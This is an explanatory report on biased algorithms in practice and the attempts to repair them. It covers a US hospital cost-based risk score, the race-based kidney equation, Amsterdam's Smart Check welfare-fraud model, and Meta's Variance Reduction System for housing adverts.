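Doctors could have corrected for the score's bias when they decided whom to enrol, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records, so access to more information does not by itself make human review an effective fix.

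After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The work required no new statistical method, and the researchers took no payment for it.

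### What became of the repair

Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped to include the improvements "in a future round of algorithm development". It is not publicly known whether a corrected version ever reached the hospitals that used the score, and none of the company statements, regulators' letters or testimony discussed here confirms that one did. Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied "remain in use today". He was referring to a family of similar products and did not say whether Impact Pro was among those still unrepaired.

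UnitedHealth publicly defended the model by saying the researchers had confirmed it to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care, which doctors could address. The first claim is correct, and the industry judged such products by the same standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

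The defence is weaker as an answer to the complaint, because hospitals bought the product to identify patients for care management, and only the developer could change what it predicted for all of them. The hospitals share responsibility for the result if Optum sold a cost forecast and they chose to ration care with it. But Obermeyer told the senators that many developers still describe cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", and a hospital that relies on such a label has little reason to look for this fault.

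On 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth's chief executive to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They argued that state law bars insurers from relying on or producing a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The demand put the burden of proof on the company, which is unusual among the cases in this field, but the regulators do not appear to have published an outcome.

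In December, two senators asked UnitedHealth, four other health companies and two federal agencies how they were addressing such bias (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Obermeyer later said these letters had a great impact. At least one competitor, Milliman, applied the study's definition to two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and reported no indication of racial bias (Milliman, 2020). Milliman had a commercial interest in that result, but the exercise shows that a developer can run the test without waiting for a regulator.

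### A federal duty that falls on hospitals and insurers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) sets out three requirements in section 92.210:

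- A covered entity must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure any of these traits.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Covered entities are recipients of federal health funding, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the insurance exchanges created under the Act. They include most of the hospitals and insurers that would use a risk score. The rule does not cover a company that only sells software to them, whereas the European and Colorado laws give developers their own duties. UnitedHealth may have duties as an insurer for the tools it uses on its own members, but the rule does not appear to cover Optum's sales to hospitals.

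Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools that determine eligibility for certain care. But the duties to identify and mitigate depend on a tool's inputs, whereas the bias in the 2019 score came from its target. Both duties would still have applied to that score because it used age and sex, which are listed traits. They would not have applied to a cost predictor that used no listed traits, even if it ranked Black patients just as badly. The general prohibition would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the bias.

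"Reasonable efforts" also leaves open how much a hospital must do about a model it cannot retrain. The hospital could ask the developer to change what the model predicts, add its own measure of health when it ranks patients, or switch products. The rule doesn't define how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

The duties to identify and mitigate took effect on 1 May 2025 and were still in force in July 2026. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported in 2025 that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions "less clear". No enforcement action under section 92.210 appears to be public. The department can ultimately suspend or end a hospital's funding, but this power will influence hospitals only if they expect the department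 to investigate.

### What a hospital would have to test

Hospitals also had no agreed quantitative method in 2024 for routinely assessing whether a deployed model would produce biased results, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. Checklists do exist, including *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which calls the fault in the cost score "label bias" and asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A hospital can answer that question before it buys a product if the developer discloses the target.

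A hospital that had bought the risk score could repeat the 2019 study's central comparison by sorting patients by score and comparing the health of Black and white patients in each band. It would need the scores and its own medical records, but not the developer's code. A hospital that checked only whether the score predicted cost equally well for both groups would find almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer wants public insurance programmes to use their buying power in the same way. They would pay only for tools whose developers state what the tools predict and whose outputs hold up on independent data, both overall and in each protected group. In December 2025, Obermeyer told a U.S. House hearing that the Food and Drug Administration should likewise ask whether an AI system predicts what it is supposed to predict. Obermeyer co-founded Dandelion Health, which uses charitable funding to test developers'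 algorithms for free, and so has an interest in more testing. The proposal would still address a gap in the federal rule, because it covers a model's target and results whatever inputs the model uses.

### The kidney equation and the return of lost time

American medicine has more fully repaired a kidney formula, which is not an AI system. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. From 1999, a widely used equation adjusted the estimate for Black patients, making their kidneys appear healthier. The adjustment was based on a false theory about creatinine and on studies with few Black participants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

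The adjustment affected who could get a transplant. Patients not yet on dialysis generally start to build up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute or less. If the race adjustment raised a result by a sixth, a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would get 21 and could not start building up time until the disease got worse, while a white patient with a result of 18 could start at once.

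Removing race fixed the kidney function formula, but the cost score had never included race. National guidelines changed in 2021 to bar the race-based equations for transplant listing, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant rules, prohibited them starting 27 July 2022.

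That helped future patients, but those already on the list had lost time. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that the network's board unanimously approved a correction in December 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Every kidney programme had 365 days to review its list. The *Implementation notice* from UNOS, which ran the network, told programmes to identify their Black candidates, work out whether a race-neutral calculation would have qualified them sooner, and request the missing time. Programmes also had to notify all their kidney candidates twice, so patients did not have to discover the error themselves.

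The policy gave each candidate registered as Black the time that a race-neutral formula would have given. No other candidates could receive this correction, which might look like disparate treatment, but the old equation had adjusted only Black patients' results.

According to HealthDay's report on a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 21,119 candidates had received corrections by June 2025, gaining a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The median gain is substantial, since waits average three to five years. During the study period, 7,484 of them received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway. A better measure of the policy's effect is the rate of transplants to Black candidates, which rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off.

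The transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly, which, according to a commentary published with the study, suggested that the correction had not harmed them. The finding is good evidence against a large loss, but moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down. The overall rate was rising at the time, which may have hidden part of the effect.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some of the others had no earlier test results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, also suspected that some transplant centres had fewer resources to search for old records, which other health systems often held. Extra waiting time also could not help anyone who had died or whom doctors had never referred for a transplant.

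The repair was possible largely because the formula was public and simple. A programme could enter an old blood test into the new equation and find the date when the patient should have qualified. Professional bodies had already agreed on the replacement, so hospitals did not each have to negotiate a standard, and one national organisation could give every programme the same order and deadline. Part of the harm was also unusually easy to reverse, because the network could credit patients on the list with the waiting time they had lost.

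Some of this would be possible for the cost score too. Optum tested a new target on the records of 3.7 million patients, so hospitals could in principle find out whom a corrected score would have selected. After a finding of discrimination, the section 1557 rule allows the department to require a remedy for people who would have been in a programme if the discrimination had not occurred. A hospital could offer those patients a place now, though it cannot give back the years of nursing support they missed. Unlike transplant centres, hospitals run their care management programmes separately and have no shared list on which to correct a patient's position.

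## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a repair that did not hold in use

Amsterdam looked for bias in its welfare fraud model before the model affected anyone, whereas British police and American hospitals learned of bias in systems they were already using. The city found bias and repaired the model. When it tried the repaired model on real applications in 2023, differences between groups appeared again, mostly in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the model.

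The model, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. The city both developed and deployed the model, so it did not need a vendor's help to change it.

Much of the public evidence comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the records and returned totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures, though the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

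### Why Amsterdam tried

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The benefits office had used a risk model that could select people by nationality. The legal scholar Çapkurt (2025) writes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the staff who checked claims didn't know why the model had selected them. Some staff later said they might have searched harder for evidence to confirm a high score.

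Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Recipients must repay benefits they were not entitled to, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) points out, so the city also wanted to spare people debt. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

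The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also left out postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular inputs. Applications that scored above 0.56 received further checks.

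### The standard and who chose it

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures of how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A wrong flag here is one on an application that did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
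| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

City officials chose to equalise the second measure, which they called the false positive share. They reasoned that unnecessary investigations are a burden that each group should bear in proportion to its size. They rejected the last measure as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The chosen measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but it is more lenient towards a model that flags one group heavily. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups, it would have met its own standard for equal treatment, yet the chance of being flagged among applicants who did not need investigating would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch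 applicants.

Officials consulted the people the model would score, but the published accounts don't show that they asked them which measure to use. In late 2021 they presented the project to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Members objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed that and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

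The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and nobody asked it to vote. The city says on openresearch.amsterdam that participation played a "crucial role" in development. Participation did improve the inputs, but recipients had no say over how much unequal treatment was acceptable and no power to refuse the model.

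### How reweighting worked

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing a manual process. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

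To repair the model, the developers reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found errors more often in the second group. The weights below make errors look equally common in both groups.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
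| Western, no error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Now suppose that 80 of the non-Western applicants and 20 of the Western ones have had several addresses, and that within each group this is unrelated to errors. Before reweighting, 56% of the people with several addresses have an error on record, compared with 44% of the others. A model trained without nationality data would therefore learn to treat several addresses as a warning sign. After reweighting, the figure is 50% for both, so addresses no longer help the model predict errors.

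The city's weights moved in the same directions as these. In the next test, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the reporters later found that reweighting had widened a gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

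### The pilot

The city says its live pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%, according to Çapkurt, who cites the city's final evaluation. Applicants could opt out, but none did. An employee went through a checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed an investigation, so some wrongly flagged applicants may have avoided one.

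Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first model.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The reporters found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city's evaluation concluded that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process, and openresearch.amsterdam reports fewer false positives. The pilot's design makes this conflict hard to resolve. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register describes employees checking applications after the model had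 labelled them. Without a group of applications that caseworkers screened independently, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier screening of other applicants.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

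### Why the repair may have failed

Chance could explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and the applicants were evenly split between men and women. A 22% gap would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about 13% of pilots this size. The city could not establish from its own analysis whether the model discriminated.

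The applicants also differed from the people in the training data. Past investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low for the pilot, which would explain why the model flagged too many people and would have been easy to fix. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

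A change in the population can upset equality on the city's measure even if the model's error rates stay the same. In the earlier case, both groups have a false positive share of 14%, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch and 35% for non-Dutch applicants. If 90% of each group needed no investigation, the false positive shares would become about 24% and 31%. The gap in the pilot went the other way, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but it shows that balance on old cases is little guarantee of balance on new ones.

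Judgements about which cases were "investigation-worthy" may also have shifted. The city admitted that these were partly subjective, and different employees made them in different phases. The pilot's wrong flags fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' wrong flags had. That resemblance may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how staff judged the applications. Reweighting for nationality may also have overcorrected, though this would not directly explain the change for women.

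One pilot of this size could show that the model was not ready to replace caseworkers, but not which of these causes was responsible or that reweighting fails in general. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have added about 3,800 applications, enough that a 22% gap, if it persisted, would have been hard to attribute to chance. The city could have scored these applications without acting on the results, as it had in the earlier test.

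### A model to abandon or a test that worked

The Participation Council thought the pilot confirmed a danger it had warned about. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also argued that equalising results by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect with tests. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on government risk profiling, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026).

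The council's point about proportion does not depend on the bias results. If 3% of the pilot's applications, or about 47, were fraudulent, then at least 361 of the 408 flagged applicants had not committed fraud. The city can fairly answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt, but that is a better reason to help people with their applications than to send them to fraud investigators.

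On the other reading, the tests worked. The city discovered the problem within months and stopped, while the British police kept a setting they knew to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, nevertheless regretted that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The manual process had put women and Dutch nationals at a disadvantage too, so the value of withdrawing a system depends on what replaces it.

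The city also held the model to a standard that no selection method could meet. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that approved the project, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The city had chosen a measure of fairness, but the published accounts give no maximum gap between groups or minimum sample size for the pilot. Without those limits, officials had to decide what counted as failure after seeing the results. Stopping was still reasonable because the benefits were in dispute and further errors would have harmed real applicants.

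### After the withdrawal

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but when the city last changed the entry in September 2025, it kept the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The register does not describe what happened in the pilot.

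The city has done less about its caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a Gemeente Amsterdam letter drafted in mid-2024, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city could not fully prevent bias because every person has some. He described plans to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, and to reduce fines.

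The letter also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can show how often each group's cases contain errors, regardless of whom caseworkers tend to suspect. They can therefore provide a benchmark that the records of past investigations could not. The city does not appear to have published any results.

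## Meta's housing adverts: a numerical target set by a settlement

Amsterdam chose a measure of fairness for its welfare model but apparently never said how large a gap would be too large. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed a numerical target with the US Justice Department after the two settled a housing discrimination case in 2022. The target limits how far the audience that sees a housing advert may differ, by sex and race, from the audience the advertiser asked for. Meta met it in every published review, but outside researchers found that the system it used to do so made adverts reach fewer people for the same money.

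### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

A landlord might ask Meta to show an advert to every adult in a city. The budget will rarely stretch that far, so Meta's software decides which of them see it. Each time an eligible person uses one of Meta's platforms, the software runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's score:

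total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bids to Meta.

Suppose Meta bids $10 a click for the landlord, and the quality score adds 5 cents. Meta predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1.5% chance that a certain woman will. The advert is then worth 25 cents in his auction and 20 cents in hers. If the best rival advert is worth 22 cents in both, Meta shows the landlord's advert to him but not to her, though the landlord expressed no preference between them.

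Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an advert even when advertisers cannot target by age, gender or ZIP code. The Justice Department went further and alleged that Meta's predictions drew on users' sex and race. People who never see an advert can't know what they missed, so user complaints were unlikely to expose the problem. Much of the evidence came from journalists and from researchers who ran pairs of adverts with the same targeting and compared who saw them.

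### From a complaint in 2018 to a system in 2023

The Department of Housing and Urban Development began the case in August 2018, and in March 2019 it charged Meta with breaking the Fair Housing Act. That month, Meta settled a separate lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and agreed to remove targeting options that describe protected groups from its housing adverts. It also modified a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. A later audit, which Imana and colleagues cite, found that the modified tool still produced biased audiences.

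The Justice Department filed its complaint together with the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) on 21 June 2022. Meta denied liability but agreed to stop using the tool for housing adverts and to build a system that would reduce skewed delivery. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty the Act then allowed, according to the department's page on the case. The settlement gave nothing to users who had missed adverts.

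The agreement also did not set the target. The parties had until December 2022 to agree on one, and the U.S. Department of Justice warned that it would take Meta to court if the new system proved inadequate. Meta therefore had a good reason to offer a target the government would accept. Meta began using the Variance Reduction System for US housing adverts on 9 January 2023, almost four and a half years after the first complaint.

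### What the target measures

An impression is one showing of an advert to one person. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The target compares two shares for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
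- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular advert.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and 40% of the advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Matching the eligible audience would mean moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men. For race, the sum covers four categories: White, Hispanic, African American and other.

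The target limits the share of adverts that may have a high variance. In a joint letter with Meta, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court the limit for each stage. The table gives the limits for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that acted as outside reviewer.

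| Limit on variance | Adverts that had to meet it by April 2023 | Adverts that had to meet it from December 2023 | Adverts that met it, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets covered all adverts with at least 300 impressions, and smaller adverts had none.

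Unlike the standards in the police and welfare cases, this one lets an engineer determine exactly when the system has failed. But it still allows considerable unequal treatment. Nearly a fifth of the larger adverts may have a variance above 10% by race, with no limit on how far above. The formula can also miss the complete exclusion of a small group. If Black users had an eligible ratio of 8% and an advert reached none of them, with their share going to white users, the variance would be 8% and the advert would pass the 10% limit.

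The baseline also needs care because it counts impressions rather than people. Suppose an audience contains 100 men who each saw 10 adverts last month and 100 women who each saw 30. The eligible ratios are 25% and 75%, so an advert with 75% of its impressions going to women counts as perfectly balanced. Meta has a sensible reason to count impressions, since people who use Facebook more give it more chances to show them adverts. But the system does not correct for differences in how much each group uses the platform.

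### How the system changes who sees an advert

Advertisers must declare housing adverts, and Meta also checks for undeclared ones. Once a declared advert is running, the system regularly measures its variance. A machine learning module trained on past data uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the potential viewer to raise or lower the bid for that viewer. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race directly.

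In the landlord's auction, raising the bid for the woman from $10 to $12 would make the advert worth 23 cents, enough to beat the rival's 22. Lowering the bid for the man to $8 would make the advert worth 21 cents, so he would no longer see it. Either change would treat them equally, but only raising the bid would let the woman see the advert.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask them about race, so it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which takes a person's surname and ZIP code area and estimates the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta assigns each person to the most probable group using a 50% threshold. It then adds random noise to the total for each group, a technique called differential privacy, to stop anyone from working out how it classified an individual.

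Wrong guesses about race can hide a disparity. Suppose an audience is half Black and half white, 40% of an advert's impressions go to Black users and 60% to white users, and the method misclassifies a fifth of each group as the other. Meta would count 44% of the impressions as going to Black users (four fifths of 40%, plus one fifth of 60%). The measured variance would be 6% instead of the true 10%. At that error rate, an advert with a true variance of 16% would have a measured variance of just under 10%. The actual error rate among Meta's users is not public, but Imana and colleagues cite evidence that such methods can be highly inaccurate and that ignoring the errors can make disparities look smaller.

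### What the reviewer could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months Meta gave the firm a table with a row for each housing advert, showing the eligible audience's impressions and the advert's own impressions by group. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the share of adverts within each limit. Its results for May to August 2024 matched Meta's exactly.

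This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the numbers in the table were accurate. Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions, so it tested the earlier steps by inventing 10 million users and 10,000 adverts and comparing Meta's processing of them with its own. It found that Meta sampled audiences fairly and estimated race as described, and that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold, which it accepted as standard practice. Guidehouse did not place test adverts and received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

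Imana and colleagues also complain that Meta did not tell the reviewer, Guidehouse, how much noise it added. But Guidehouse cites the agreement on the targets throughout its report and says the agreement defines the noise settings, which suggests that Meta did disclose them to Guidehouse. The settings are not public, so an outsider whose measurements disagree with Meta's cannot tell whether noise is the reason.

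The settlement would have allowed a closer review. Guidehouse could request anything it considered necessary to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes over access. But Guidehouse's task was to verify that Meta met the target, which did not cover cost or the number of people reached. Missing the target also carried no automatic penalty. After one missed period, Meta would have had to explain why and propose a remedy. After two in a row, the parties could have started a formal dispute.

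### A test that did not depend on Meta's data

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the system on real adverts. They ran each advert twice, once with the system and once without. Running real housing adverts undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used other adverts and declared them to be about housing when they wanted the system on. Of the six adverts, one was for a hair product likely to appeal to Black women, one was for golf, two were for universities, and two were for insurance and financial products.

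The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an advert but not their race, so the researchers uploaded only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from the region. Each advert ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. Six adverts, two characteristics (race and sex) and three audiences made 36 pairs, half for each characteristic.

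Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, as it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of adverts with the system switched on. This is somewhat circular, because it measures the system partly against its own results. But the estimates were very close to the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to the voter lists (42% Black by one method and 43% by the other), so the fall in variance is probably real.

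Across the 36 pairs, adverts with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Meta does not tell advertisers about the bid adjustments, so a landlord could not know why the same budget reached fewer people. To stop the two versions of each advert from bidding against each other, the researchers ran them on separate audiences, so some of the difference in any one pair may come from other advertisers' bids. Because the researchers tested small budgets in a single state, the average cost increase may be different for a national housing campaign.

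Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts in October 2023, without publishing a target for them. The researchers labelled the hair advert as each category in turn. Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions under the housing label and 55% to 60% under the job and credit labels. The job and credit results were close to the 60% to 65% recorded without the system, and their variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one advert and three audiences, but Meta's system of the same name had a much weaker effect under the job and credit labels, for which no court required a numerical target.

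### Meeting the target without the intended benefit

Imana and colleagues also found that Meta could meet the target in ways that would do little for people looking for a home.

The variance is calculated from impressions, which include repeat showings to the same person. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The researchers recommend counting reach, the number of different people who see an advert. Repetition has some value because people overlook adverts, but showing an advert repeatedly to one woman does nothing for the women who never see it.

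**A small advert counts as much as a large one.** The target allows 19% of the larger adverts to exceed 10% by race, and Meta could in principle choose which. The researchers examined about 33,000 political adverts from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these adverts accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for about 19%. Housing adverts may be distributed differently, and there is no evidence that Meta exempts its biggest customers. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that it does not, because adverts with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than all adverts with at least 300. But that category groups an advert with 1,001 impressions with one that has a million. Guidehouse received the impressions for each advert, so it could have reported what share of all impressions came from adverts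 within the limits.

**Levelling down is allowed.** Suppose an advert with a 50/50 eligible audience gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, a variance of 10%. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the advert 200 more times to women or 200 fewer times to men. Earlier simulations by other researchers had predicted that fairness rules for adverts could reduce impressions in this way unless they protected the total.

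The hair advert suggests that this happens in practice. In four of its six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, which is worse than ordinary levelling down because even the under-served group lost. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain as many. Missing a hair advert does little harm, but the auction would handle an advert for a flat in the same way. A rule that impressions must not fall when the system is switched on would prevent this. Somebody would have to pay for the extra impressions, and the researchers suggest that Meta share the cost.

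### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method to find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable. They divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In another 36 comparisons with the same total budget, the split campaigns reached more people than Meta's system did in the vast majority of cases, in every group. So at least some of the extra cost comes from the way Meta built its system.

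The method is not ready to replace Meta's module. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and the researchers compared reach and cost but did not show that split campaigns would meet the settlement's limits. With two sexes and Meta's four racial categories, a small landlord's budget would have to cover eight campaigns. Landlords also cannot target by race, and should not be able to, so Meta would have to split the audience using its own estimates. Sorting people by estimated race before spending on adverts would be harder to defend against a claim of disparate treatment than using a module that never receives an individual's race. Imana and colleagues present the method as proof that better options exist, and their evidence for that narrower claim is good.

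Meta could also stop guessing which adverts people want. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a paper for the civil rights organisation Upturn, recommends asking users which adverts about economic opportunities they would like to see. Imana and colleagues similarly suggest letting users switch off Meta's predictions of relevance for housing, job and credit adverts. A woman looking for a flat could then see the landlord's advert even if Meta could not tell from her past clicks that she was moving.

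### The case for the system

In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice called the result a new standard for addressing discrimination by machine learning, and noted that no court had previously overseen Meta's advert targeting and delivery. The department had concluded that the system would substantially reduce the variances it had complained about, and the independent test supports that conclusion.

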